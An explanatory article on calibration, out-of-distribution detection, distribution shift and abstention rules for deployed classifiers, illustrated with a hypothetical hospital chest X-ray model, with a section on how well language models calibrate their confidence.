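# Calibration, out-of-distribution detection and slice discovery as safeguards for deployed machine-learning models

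## What a deployed model can get wrong, and which check addresses it

Calibration, out-of-distribution detection and slice discovery help limit the damage from a machine-learning model's mistakes once people rely on its output. Calibration adjusts the model's confidence in its predictions to match how often they are right. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Slice discovery automatically searches for subgroups of cases (slices) that share a describable feature and on which the model errs more than average. Engineers usually pair these techniques with abstention (selective prediction), where the system withholds a doubtful prediction and sends the case to a fallback such as a human reviewer. They also monitor the incoming data for changes.

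*Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine learning, advises designers to treat a model as an unreliable component, since any single prediction may be wrong, and to plan the rest of the system accordingly. This is hard because a check that works well against one kind of mistake can miss another entirely.

### Classifiers, confidence and held-out data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs agree as far as possible with the labels, meaning the known right answers, on a large collection of examples. For a new input x, a typical neural network computes a raw score zₖ for every class k and turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

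p(k | x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest p is the prediction, and that p usually serves as the confidence, which users read as the chance that the prediction is right. Suppose a chest X-ray model computes 0.04 for "collapsed lung" and 0.96 for "no collapsed lung". It then predicts "no collapsed lung" with 96% confidence, but the formula does not guarantee that 96 out of 100 such predictions are correct. The numbers also add up to 1 for any input, even a photograph of a dog, because the list of classes has no entry for "none of these".

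Developers usually divide their labelled data into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose among versions and settings, and keep the test set until the end to estimate accuracy on cases that played no part in building the model. In some medical papers, "validation" means the final test. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) documented this inconsistency in studies of diagnostic imaging in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*.

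Accuracy on a test set is an average over cases from the same source as the training data, but a deployed model is used on cases from other sources. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* distinguishes internal validation, on held-back cases from the original dataset, from external validation, on data from elsewhere. It cites a review in which most models did worse externally, with almost a quarter of the studies reporting a loss of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. An older survey, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, covers studies from 2015 to 2019 and reports an average loss of 6%, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Those models are now outdated, but the spread is more troubling than the average because nobody could tell from a test-set score where in that range a given hospital would fall.

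Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested one product at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, checking its results against CT scans. Its accuracy for collapsed lung was 98%, but only 21 of the 940 patients had a collapse visible on the X-ray. The software found 19 of them and raised 21 false alarms, so it made 23 errors and 52.5% of its alarms were wrong. A rule that never reported a collapsed lung would have made 21 errors, scoring slightly higher on accuracy while missing every patient who had one. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* examines a similar figure from an emergency department, where 99.7% of the software's negative results for collapsed lung were correct. Only 4 of the 346 X-rays showed a collapse,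 and the software missed one of them.

### A hospital with 10,000 X-rays a month

To illustrate how the checks differ, suppose a hospital uses a model to look for collapsed lung (pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall) in chest X-rays. The model processes 10,000 adult X-rays a month and is right on 90% of them, so it gets 1,000 wrong. It also processes 200 scans of a kind absent from the training data, such as children's scans.

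A silent error is a wrong prediction that the system accepts, so nobody reviews it. With no checks in place, all 1,000 errors are silent, as are any the model makes on the extra 200 scans.

The 90% figure does not show how many errors are missed collapses, how many are false alarms, or whether they fall evenly across patients. *Planning for Mistakes* warns against treating errors as random. A train's obstacle detector could be right 99.99% of the time and still fail consistently on wheelchair users. A second copy of the model would not help, because it would make the same mistake on the same input.

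The figure of 200 children's scans is also plausible. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that children supply from under 1% to about 3% of the images in four large public collections of chest X-rays.

### Five questions about the model's output

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 96% of the diagnoses it makes with 96% confidence should be correct. A single scan can't show this, so testing calibration requires comparing many such predictions with the true diagnoses. If only 85 in 100 are correct, the model is overconfident, and developers can adjust its confidence scores with a formula fitted to labelled cases.

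Whether to use a particular prediction is a separate question, because the answer depends on the consequences of an error as well as its probability. A 4% chance of error may be acceptable for sorting a worklist but too high for sending a breathless patient home. An abstention rule uses a threshold on a score to determine whether to use the prediction.

Averages can also hide a group of patients for whom the model performs poorly. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a commercial product on X-rays of emergency and intensive-care patients lying on their backs. It detected 61% of collapsed lungs overall, including 97% of large collapses and 45% of small ones. It detected 69.5% of those in the upper part of the lung and 37.5% of those in the lower part. Skin folds caused 10 of its 19 false alarms.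 Radiologists already know most of these weak points and can test for them by name. Slice discovery is meant to find weak points that nobody thought to list.

A deployed model may also receive inputs that don't resemble its training data. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies of models trained on adults and applied to children, and all but two reported worse performance. One chest X-ray tool in the review had an AUROC between 0.973 and 0.996 in children. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, here diseased above healthy; 0.5 is guessing.) But the tool detected only half of the collapsed lungs in children up to about two years old, and a threshold chosen for children raised that only to 60%.

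However, a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* found a tool for adults clinically acceptable in children, with better results at ages 7 to 14 than at 2 to 6. An earlier study, *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, covered 2,273 children's X-rays, and accuracy rose from 87.5% to 96.9% when the researchers left out cases of enlarged hearts and children aged two or under. An OOD detector that diverted all 200 children's scans at the hospital would probably divert many that the model would have read correctly.

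Finally, a change that affects all incoming scans can be impossible to notice in any one of them. If a new X-ray machine makes every image slightly brighter, no single image looks odd, but a thousand of them differ plainly from last month's thousand. In the 2021 lecture slides *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich also distinguishes judging one query from combining evidence across a batch, and considers the batch particularly important for detecting distribution shift.

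| Check | Question | What it looks at | Needs labels? | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Does 96% confidence mean 96% right? | The confidence of one prediction, judged against outcomes over many | Yes, for fitting and for checking | Fitting before; rechecking after, as labels arrive |
| Abstention | Should this prediction be used? | One prediction | Yes for choosing the threshold, no for applying it | Threshold before; in force on every case after |
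| Slice discovery | Is there a subgroup where the model fails? | A group of cases | Yes, to know which predictions were wrong | Mainly before; again after, on reviewed cases |
| OOD detection | Is this input unlike the training data? | One input | No diagnoses needed in operation | Construction before; in force on every input after |
| Shift detection | Has the whole stream changed? | A stream of inputs or predictions | No for noticing a change, yes for confirming that accuracy fell | After |

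Labels are the hardest item in this table to obtain. After release they arrive late, if at all, and not for a representative sample of patients. Basar and colleagues could include only people who had also had a CT scan, and they caution that these people don't represent everyone who gets a chest X-ray. A monthly accuracy figure based on CT-confirmed diagnoses would have the same bias.

The line between before and after release is also less sharp than the last column suggests. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) identify uses for OOD techniques as early as data collection, where they can expose gaps between the training data and the conditions in which the system is supposed to operate.

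### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. It is a harmful shift if it lowers the model's accuracy, which not every shift does. Write X for the image and Y for the right answer. Their joint distribution splits in two ways,

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y),

and most of the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

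Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right answer for a given input, P(Y | X), does not. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner with a different contrast, but a radiologist would read any given image the same way as before. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as common causes. By contrast, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) classifies differences in imaging equipment as a change in P(X | Y), because the equipment alters how the same disease appears.

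Semantic shift occurs when a model receives inputs from classes that its training data did not contain. For example, if a wrist X-ray enters the chest X-ray queue by mistake, neither "collapsed lung" nor "no collapsed lung" is a sensible answer. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term in this sense. Hodge and colleagues also apply it to label shift and concept shift, but the narrower use separates problems that need different fixes.

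Label shift is a change in class frequencies, P(Y), while the appearance of each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. For example, collapsed lungs might become more common after a hospital opens a trauma unit. Across the hospitals that Basar and colleagues studied, the share of patients with a collapsed lung ranged from 0 of 299 to 17 of 250. Label shift changes how often an alarm is right, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model detects 90% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 98% of the other scans. About half of its alarms are right if 2.2% of patients have a collapsed lung, and about 77% are right if 6.8% do.

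The definition of label shift therefore has to hold P(X | Y) fixed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) holds P(Y | X) fixed instead, which would make label shift a case of covariate shift. The paper is still right that each repair suits a particular kind of shift. Adjusting the model's outputs for a new disease frequency works if only the frequency changed, but can badly damage calibration if the real cause is a new scanner.

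Under concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, if the radiology department starts counting a thin rim of air, which it used to ignore, as a collapsed lung, some images that were correctly labelled negative last week are positive this week. Because the images look the same as before, no check that uses only inputs and predictions can detect the change. Detecting it requires new labels or notice from the department.

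Real shifts mix these kinds. Children's chests differ from adults' in size and proportion, which is covariate shift. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* also suggests that software designed for adults can mistake the thymus, a gland prominent in young children, for an enlarged heart. This is concept shift, because a similar shadow calls for a different diagnosis in a child. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* points out that methods designed for only one of these shifts cannot handle both together.

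### The limit of a single score

An abstention rule compares one number with a threshold. It handles two scans that both score 0.97 the same way, even if one shows a typical adult and the other an infant. This suggests that abstention can catch only the errors that show up in that score, a claim to test against the evidence.

Dietterich lists four threats to a classifier's competence: ambiguous features, noisy labels for similar cases, little training data nearby, and a true class that was absent from training. An ordinary classifier issues a prediction in all four situations. When two classes are hard to tell apart or the labels are close to a coin toss, a well-calibrated confidence drops towards 50%, so a confidence threshold can catch the case. When training data is sparse or the true class is missing, confidence may stay high. Muringathuparambil and colleagues describe an infant with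 a large collection of fluid around the heart, for whom MedGemma, a general medical model that writes reports on images, reported a normal heart size and clear lungs, with no sign that the report might be wrong. A single case is little evidence of how often such errors occur.

Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral dissertation on selective prediction, notes that the largest class probability tends to be too high on ambiguous or unrecognisable inputs, and that after a shift an abstention rule may accept cases from outside the training distribution. The rule may also abstain too often, and that possibility weakens the case for separate detectors. If unfamiliar scans and weak subgroups mostly received low confidence, one well-chosen threshold would divert them along with the ordinary doubtful cases, and separate detectors would add little except expense. For the hospital,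 the value of those detectors depends largely on whether the 1,000 errors and the 200 children's scans have confidence near 55% or near 97%.

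## Making stated confidence match observed accuracy

The hospital's 1,000 monthly errors would be easy to catch if the model reported a confidence near 55% on all of them. Suppose the radiology department checks this by establishing the true diagnosis for one month's 10,000 adult scans. (The hospital and its figures are invented.) On 8,000 scans, the model's mean confidence is 99% and its accuracy is 96%. On the other 2,000, its mean confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 66%.

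| Scans | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Errors implied by the confidence | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 confident | 99% | 96% | 80 | 320 |
| 2,000 doubtful | 75% | 66% | 500 | 680 |
| All 10,000 | 94.2% | 90% | 580 | 1,000 |

About two-thirds of the errors are on the doubtful scans. The other 320 are in predictions made with 99% confidence, where a doctor who took that figure literally would expect only 80 errors.

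### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. Write Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the right one and P̂ for the confidence. A model has perfect calibration if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test can establish this exactly, because hardly any two scans have identical confidence. Engineers therefore sort the predictions into bins, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Both of the hospital's groups lie below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident on both. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, so a large dip may reflect only a dozen scans.

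Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

For the hospital, this is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also report the largest gap in any bin, which is 9 percentage points in the hospital's case.

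ECE depends on where the bin boundaries are. In a bin from 70% to 80%, half the cases might have 72% confidence and be right 60% of the time, while the other half have 78% confidence and are right 90% of the time. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so it adds nothing to the ECE, even though every confidence in it is off by 12 points. Splitting the bin at 75% would make these errors count toward the ECE.

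Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because each one holds few cases. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 75% confidence to 20 scans. It should get 15 right, but the number varies by chance, and the average gap between accuracy and confidence is about 7.6 percentage points. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these chance differences never cancel, and a small test set can make a good model look miscalibrated. With 2,000 scans in the bin, the average gap is below one point.

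Changing how ECE is computed can partly remedy this. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that bins with equal numbers of cases have roughly equal estimation error. Dietterich prefers a kernel version of ECE, which replaces the hard edges between bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences. With either method, an ECE is hard to interpret without the number of cases used to compute it.

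A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful, either. If the hospital's model attached 90% to every scan, its ECE would be exactly zero, but nobody could tell a clear scan from a doubtful one. The Brier score penalises this. Let aᵢ be 1 if prediction i is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − aᵢ)²

A lower score is better. Dietterich splits the score into a calibration part and a refinement part. The refinement part is small when the model separates cases it gets right from cases it gets wrong. If every scan in a group has that group's mean confidence, the hospital's calibration part is 0.8 × 0.03² + 0.2 × 0.09² = 0.0023. The refinement part is 0.8 × 0.96 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.0756, for a total of about 0.078. Giving every scan a confidence of 90% reduces the calibration part to zero but produces a worse total of 0.09.

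Miscalibration accounts for only 3% of the hospital's Brier score, so correcting it completely would barely change the score. This is a weakness of the Brier score, because using it to compare two models mostly shows how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the true class. With two classes, a wrong prediction has a loss of 1.4 at 75% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Ovadia and colleagues warn that log loss can put too much weight on extreme probabilities, since a few very confident errors can dominate the average.

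### Repairing an overconfident model

Neural networks can become overconfident even though they usually learn by minimising log loss, which penalises overconfidence. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network from 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016 on small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate but much too confident. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by raising its confidence. The higher confidence carries over to new images, which the network classifies less accurately. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting on log loss.

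Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved what causes miscalibration, and the networks they studied are now outdated. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites later theory in which calibration does not simply worsen as models grow, so overfitting is probably not the whole explanation.

Whatever the cause of the mismatch, developers can correct a model's stated confidence without retraining it. They need a calibration set of labelled cases that the model did not train on, and a second labelled set to check the result.

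**Temperature scaling** divides all of the model's raw scores by one number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The developer computes the log loss on the calibration set at several temperatures, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and applies it to every new scan. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

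With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores. For simplicity, this example gives every scan in each of the hospital's groups the same score difference. A confidence of 99% corresponds to a difference of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60. Dividing by the temperature of 1.45 gives 3.17, or 96% confidence, which matches that group's accuracy. For the doubtful scans, 75% corresponds to a difference of 1.10, and dividing by 1.45 gives 0.76, or about 68%. Their accuracy is 66%, so a gap of 2 points remains. Closing it would take a temperature of 1.66, but temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every scan. The ECE still falls from 0.042 to about 0.004.

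Temperature scaling can fail when the calibration set is small. Mattei and Loureiro show that the log loss has a single best temperature as long as the model makes at least one error on the calibration set. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 100%. A model with 90% accuracy has about a one-in-eight chance of making no errors on 20 scans. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the procedure can never make the model more confident.

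**Histogram binning** makes no assumption about the shape of the error. The developer divides the confidence range into bins, measures the accuracy in each bin on the calibration set, and replaces any new confidence with the measured accuracy of its bin. At the hospital, 99% becomes 96% and 75% becomes 66%, which corrects both groups. However, every scan in a bin receives the same confidence, and each bin needs enough labels of its own. With 100 labelled scans in the doubtful bin, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of almost 5 points.

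**Isotonic regression** sets the bins from the data while ensuring that a higher original confidence never receives a lower corrected one. It sorts the calibration cases by confidence and assigns each a 1 if the prediction was right and a 0 if it was wrong. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two into their average, and it repeats this until the values never decrease. For example, suppose six scans have confidences of 55, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%, and the model was wrong on the 55% and 70% scans. The starting values are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The 1 at 60% is higher than the 0 at 70%, so both become 0.5, and no further merging is needed. The method now corrects 80% to 100%, which three correct predictions can't justify, and this shows how easily it overfits.

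Dietterich estimates from experiments published in 2005 that isotonic regression needs 4,000 to 8,000 calibration cases, though the higher figure is uncertain. He estimates that Platt scaling, a two-parameter relative of temperature scaling, needs about 500. A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans should therefore start with temperature scaling, while one with 10,000 has enough data for the more flexible methods.

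In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, the simplest method also did best overall. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for histogram binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. Matrix scaling, which fits a separate weight for every pair of classes, raised ECE to 25.5% because it had about 10,000 parameters and only 5,000 images to fit them on. Histogram binning did better than temperature scaling on a set of car photographs and on one of the five networks in a 10-class photograph test, so the paper's summary that temperature scaling beat all other methods on images is slightly overstated. Mattei and Loureiro later reported that matrix scaling can compete with temperature scaling if developers constrain its parameters carefully, but they also prove that temperature scaling is the only method in this linear family that never changes a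 prediction.

With two classes, temperature scaling preserves the ranking of scans by confidence, so an abstention rule that accepts a fixed share of scans accepts the same ones before and after scaling.

### Subgroups that cancel out

Suppose the hospital has recalibrated the model so that it reports 96% confidence on each of the 8,000 confident scans, which is exactly its accuracy on them. On 400 of these scans, all from one subgroup, the model is right only 60% of the time. Its 160 errors on the subgroup are half of all its errors on the 8,000 scans. It is right on 97.9% of the other 7,600, and this slight underconfidence cancels the severe overconfidence on the 400, so the ECE for the 8,000 scans is zero. No formula that takes only the confidence as input can fix this, because the model reports the same confidence for the subgroup as for everyone else.

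Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that rules out such cancellations. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, define it for any forecast p(x) of a yes-or-no outcome y. Here, y is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong. The definition uses a collection C of test functions c, each of which gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, depending on the input and the forecast. The multicalibration error is the worst result over the whole collection:

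max over c in C of |E[(y − p(x)) · c(x, p(x))]|

A test that gives weight 1 to the 400 scans and 0 to all others yields 0.04 × 0.36 = 0.0144 across the month's 10,000 scans. The result is small because the subgroup makes up only 4% of the scans. A developer who tolerated errors up to 0.02 would pass this model, so protecting small groups requires a strict tolerance.

Multicalibration covers only groups that some test in C can identify from the available data, though nobody has to list those groups in advance. If the 400 patients share a feature of their medical history that leaves no trace in the image, no test on images will identify them. Multicalibration also requires labels. A random sample of 500 labelled scans would contain about 20 from the subgroup, and accuracy measured on 20 scans has a standard error of 11 points. Finally, multicalibration requires an algorithm that can search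 C for violations, and finding a failing subgroup in practice is a separate problem. Once the search finds one, the developer can use it to correct the forecast and reduce its squared error.

Gollakota and colleagues connect this search to the simpler task of predicting how large the model's loss will be on each input. Any confidence already implies an estimate of this loss. With squared loss and a confidence of 96%, the expected loss is 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.038. On the 400 scans, the actual average loss is 0.60 × 0.04² + 0.40 × 0.96² = 0.370, almost ten times as much. A second program that receives the image as well as the confidence might learn to predict the higher figure. Its advantage is how much it reduces the squared error of the loss estimate.

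The main theorem links the two tasks from both sides. For a class of loss predictors and a matching collection of tests,

½ · (best advantage) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage in a slightly larger class).

In the hospital example, a program that predicted the loss correctly on the 400 scans would have an advantage of about 0.0044, so the multicalibration error would have to be at least 0.0022. If no program in the larger class has any advantage, the multicalibration error on these tests is zero. The equivalence therefore holds up to these bounds, but predicting the loss can't detect miscalibration at a confidence of 50%, because the squared loss there is always 0.25, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

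Developers can test a model's calibration by training an ordinary regression model to predict its loss. If the regression model predicts the loss better than the original model's own estimate does, the original model is miscalibrated. Some networks already have a second output that predicts their loss. By this theorem, a second output that works well is a sign that the main output could be better. Gollakota and colleagues suggest that the method should help in X-ray screening, for example, because a hospital may have doctors' observations or patient histories that the developer lacked.

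Their small experiments support the theory. They used two tables of bank customers with 13 and 15 predefined subgroups, six kinds of base model and four kinds of loss predictor. The loss predictors had a larger advantage when the base model's worst subgroup was more miscalibrated, and almost none when the base model was well calibrated overall. None of the experiments used images, where an unlisted subgroup may be much harder to pick out.

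### Calibration under distribution shift

All of these repairs assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They distorted images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also tested text classifiers on unfamiliar topics and an advertising model on data with scrambled categories.

Accuracy and calibration both deteriorated with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but its ECE rose sharply under stronger distortion. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no calibration. Ensembles were the most robust method overall. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Making a single network bigger did not help under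 medium or strong distortion.

The difference makes sense because temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input, however unusual, while the networks in an ensemble may disagree about an unfamiliar input, which lowers the confidence when their probabilities are averaged. At the hospital, a temperature of 1.45 fitted on adult scans would also be applied to the 200 children's scans, with no evidence that it suits them.

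These results are from 2019, and the networks tested are now outdated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a model's general tendency towards over- or underconfidence can hide other trends, so it is worth comparing newer models both before and after temperature scaling.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, confirmed that temperature scaling lowers ECE on ordinary test images. They also tested distorted photographs and cancer-detection slides from a hospital system not used in training. As the distortion became stronger, confidence became a worse guide to which predictions were right. This agrees with the 2019 findings, but the shift experiments measured accuracy among accepted predictions rather than ECE, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration. Several of the networks were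 also designs from 2016.

### Calibration of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers can get a confidence score for its answer in three ways.

One way to measure a language model's confidence is to read its token probabilities directly. This works for a multiple-choice question, where the single token "B" is the whole answer. It works less well for open questions, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Many commercial providers also withhold these probabilities.

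Developers can ask a language model to state its confidence as a number. This needs only one response and works with any language model, but the number is generated text and may depend on the wording of the request.

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. If 35 of 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence in "Paris" is 70%. This method handles open questions, but it requires many responses and a reliable way to group them by meaning.

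In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied agreement among a model's responses to the same question. They ran over 650 experiments with models from four families and four sets of maths and factual questions, using 50 responses per question. Base models, even small ones, were well calibrated in nearly all experiments when they answered directly. These models are trained only to predict text, and their token probabilities are usually well calibrated too.

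The proposed explanation starts from log loss. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to one answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would reduce the loss, so if the adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it. This requires the model to predict, before it writes the first token, how often it will give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to predict the distribution of answers from the question alone. Models for which this was easy were also better calibrated. One step of the argument has a full proof, while the others rest on weaker theorems and experiments.

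Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often breaks this calibration. Many of the assistants in the study were overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version further trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on preferences between answers was significantly miscalibrated. Unlike log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, preference training rewards answers that people or other models like better.

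Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on maths problems, sometimes by making models underconfident. When base models reasoned before answering school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but the share of their responses that gave it was much lower than its accuracy. In a hospital, such underconfidence would lead to extra reviews, which are safer than missed diagnoses.

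The evidence on newer models mostly concerns stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 15 models with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, while five models did worse than 0.1875. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newest models. One human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105.

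The paper presents the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also rewards accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper ranks as best calibrated, was underconfident on all four types of question, and its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro disappears when the scores are rounded to three decimals. The paper also finds that more reasoning effort generally helped GPT-5, whose score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.121 at high effort. But more reasoning can improve the score just by producing more right answers, so this finding doesn't contradict the results of Nakkiran and colleagues.

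Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked more recent models to read charts and state their confidence. Subtracting accuracy from mean confidence gives the overall bias of each model:

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% | −6.2 |
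| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% | −1.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% | −5.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 |

Four of the six models were underconfident, so post-training doesn't always make models overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the most overconfident, although its preview version tied for the best score in *ConfidenceBench*. Good results on one task evidently don't guarantee good calibration on another. The table is a rough guide because it uses variants of only 34 questions, and averaging the differences lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

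The close match for GPT-5.6-sol also comes from a quiz that was easy for it. On 41 harder questions about financial documents, its accuracy was 82.9% when it received only the relevant files and 78.9% when it had to find them among many others. Sánchez reports that the models' stated confidence in this test was the same for right and wrong answers. If so, temperature scaling could lower their average confidence but not identify the errors. The test comes from a single author at a company, and several of its conclusions depend on how the grading program marked the answers.

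None of these three studies compares token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement on the same questions, so they don't establish which measure works best on current models. Developers who want to use any of these measures as a probability need labelled answers from their own task.

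## Setting a rule for when the model abstains

Calibration can establish that a scan has an 8% chance of being misdiagnosed. An abstention rule then determines whether a radiologist should review it.

A selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier with such a rule, which accepts a prediction only if its score reaches a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write this decision as g(x), which is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a withheld one. Coverage is the average of g(x), the share of cases accepted. Selective risk is the error rate among them:

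selective risk = E[error(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Selective risk and coverage mean little unless they are read together. A system can get a selective risk near zero by accepting only a few obvious scans, or full coverage by accepting every scan, regardless of how many it gets wrong.

### Weighing errors against reviews

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal study of abstention to two papers by Chi-Keung Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule follows from comparing two costs. Let p be the chance that the prediction is right, and assume for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Using the prediction costs (1 − p) × (cost of an error) on average. Abstaining costs one review. The system should therefore abstain when

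1 − p > (cost of a review) / (cost of an error).

If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the system should abstain whenever the chance of error is above 5%. With two classes, that chance never exceeds 50%, so abstaining is never worthwhile if a review costs more than half as much as an error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a review cost that can vary by case. For example, a review might cost three times as much at night, when one radiologist is on duty, which would raise the threshold to 15%.

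The rule works properly only if the model's confidence matches its chance of being correct. If the hospital's model assigns 97% confidence to its prediction for a scan, the implied chance of error is 3%, so the scan passes. Calibration with the hospital's temperature of 1.45 lowers that confidence to about 92%, and the scan goes to a radiologist because the chance of error is now about 8%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which never happens in practice.

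On the hospital's 10,000 adult scans, the rule accepts the 8,000 confident ones and withholds the 2,000 doubtful ones, so coverage is 80%. Each accepted scan has a 4% chance of error, so selective risk is 4% and the expected number of errors is 320. Generalized risk, the share of all scans that end as silent errors, is 320 out of 10,000, or 3.2%.

| Policy | Reviews | Silent errors | Total cost, in reviews |
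|---|---|---|---|
| Use every prediction | 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Abstain above a 5% chance of error | 2,000 | 320 | 8,400 |
| Review every scan | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Abstention cuts the cost by more than half compared with using every prediction, but by only 16% compared with reviewing every scan. This smaller saving depends on how much an error costs. At 20 reviews per error, each accepted scan has an expected cost of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 reviews, just under the cost of reviewing it. At 25 reviews per error, the saving would disappear, and above that the rule would send every scan to a radiologist. A hospital that can't say whether an error costs 15 reviews or 30 therefore doesn't yet know whether the model should decide any scans without a radiologist.

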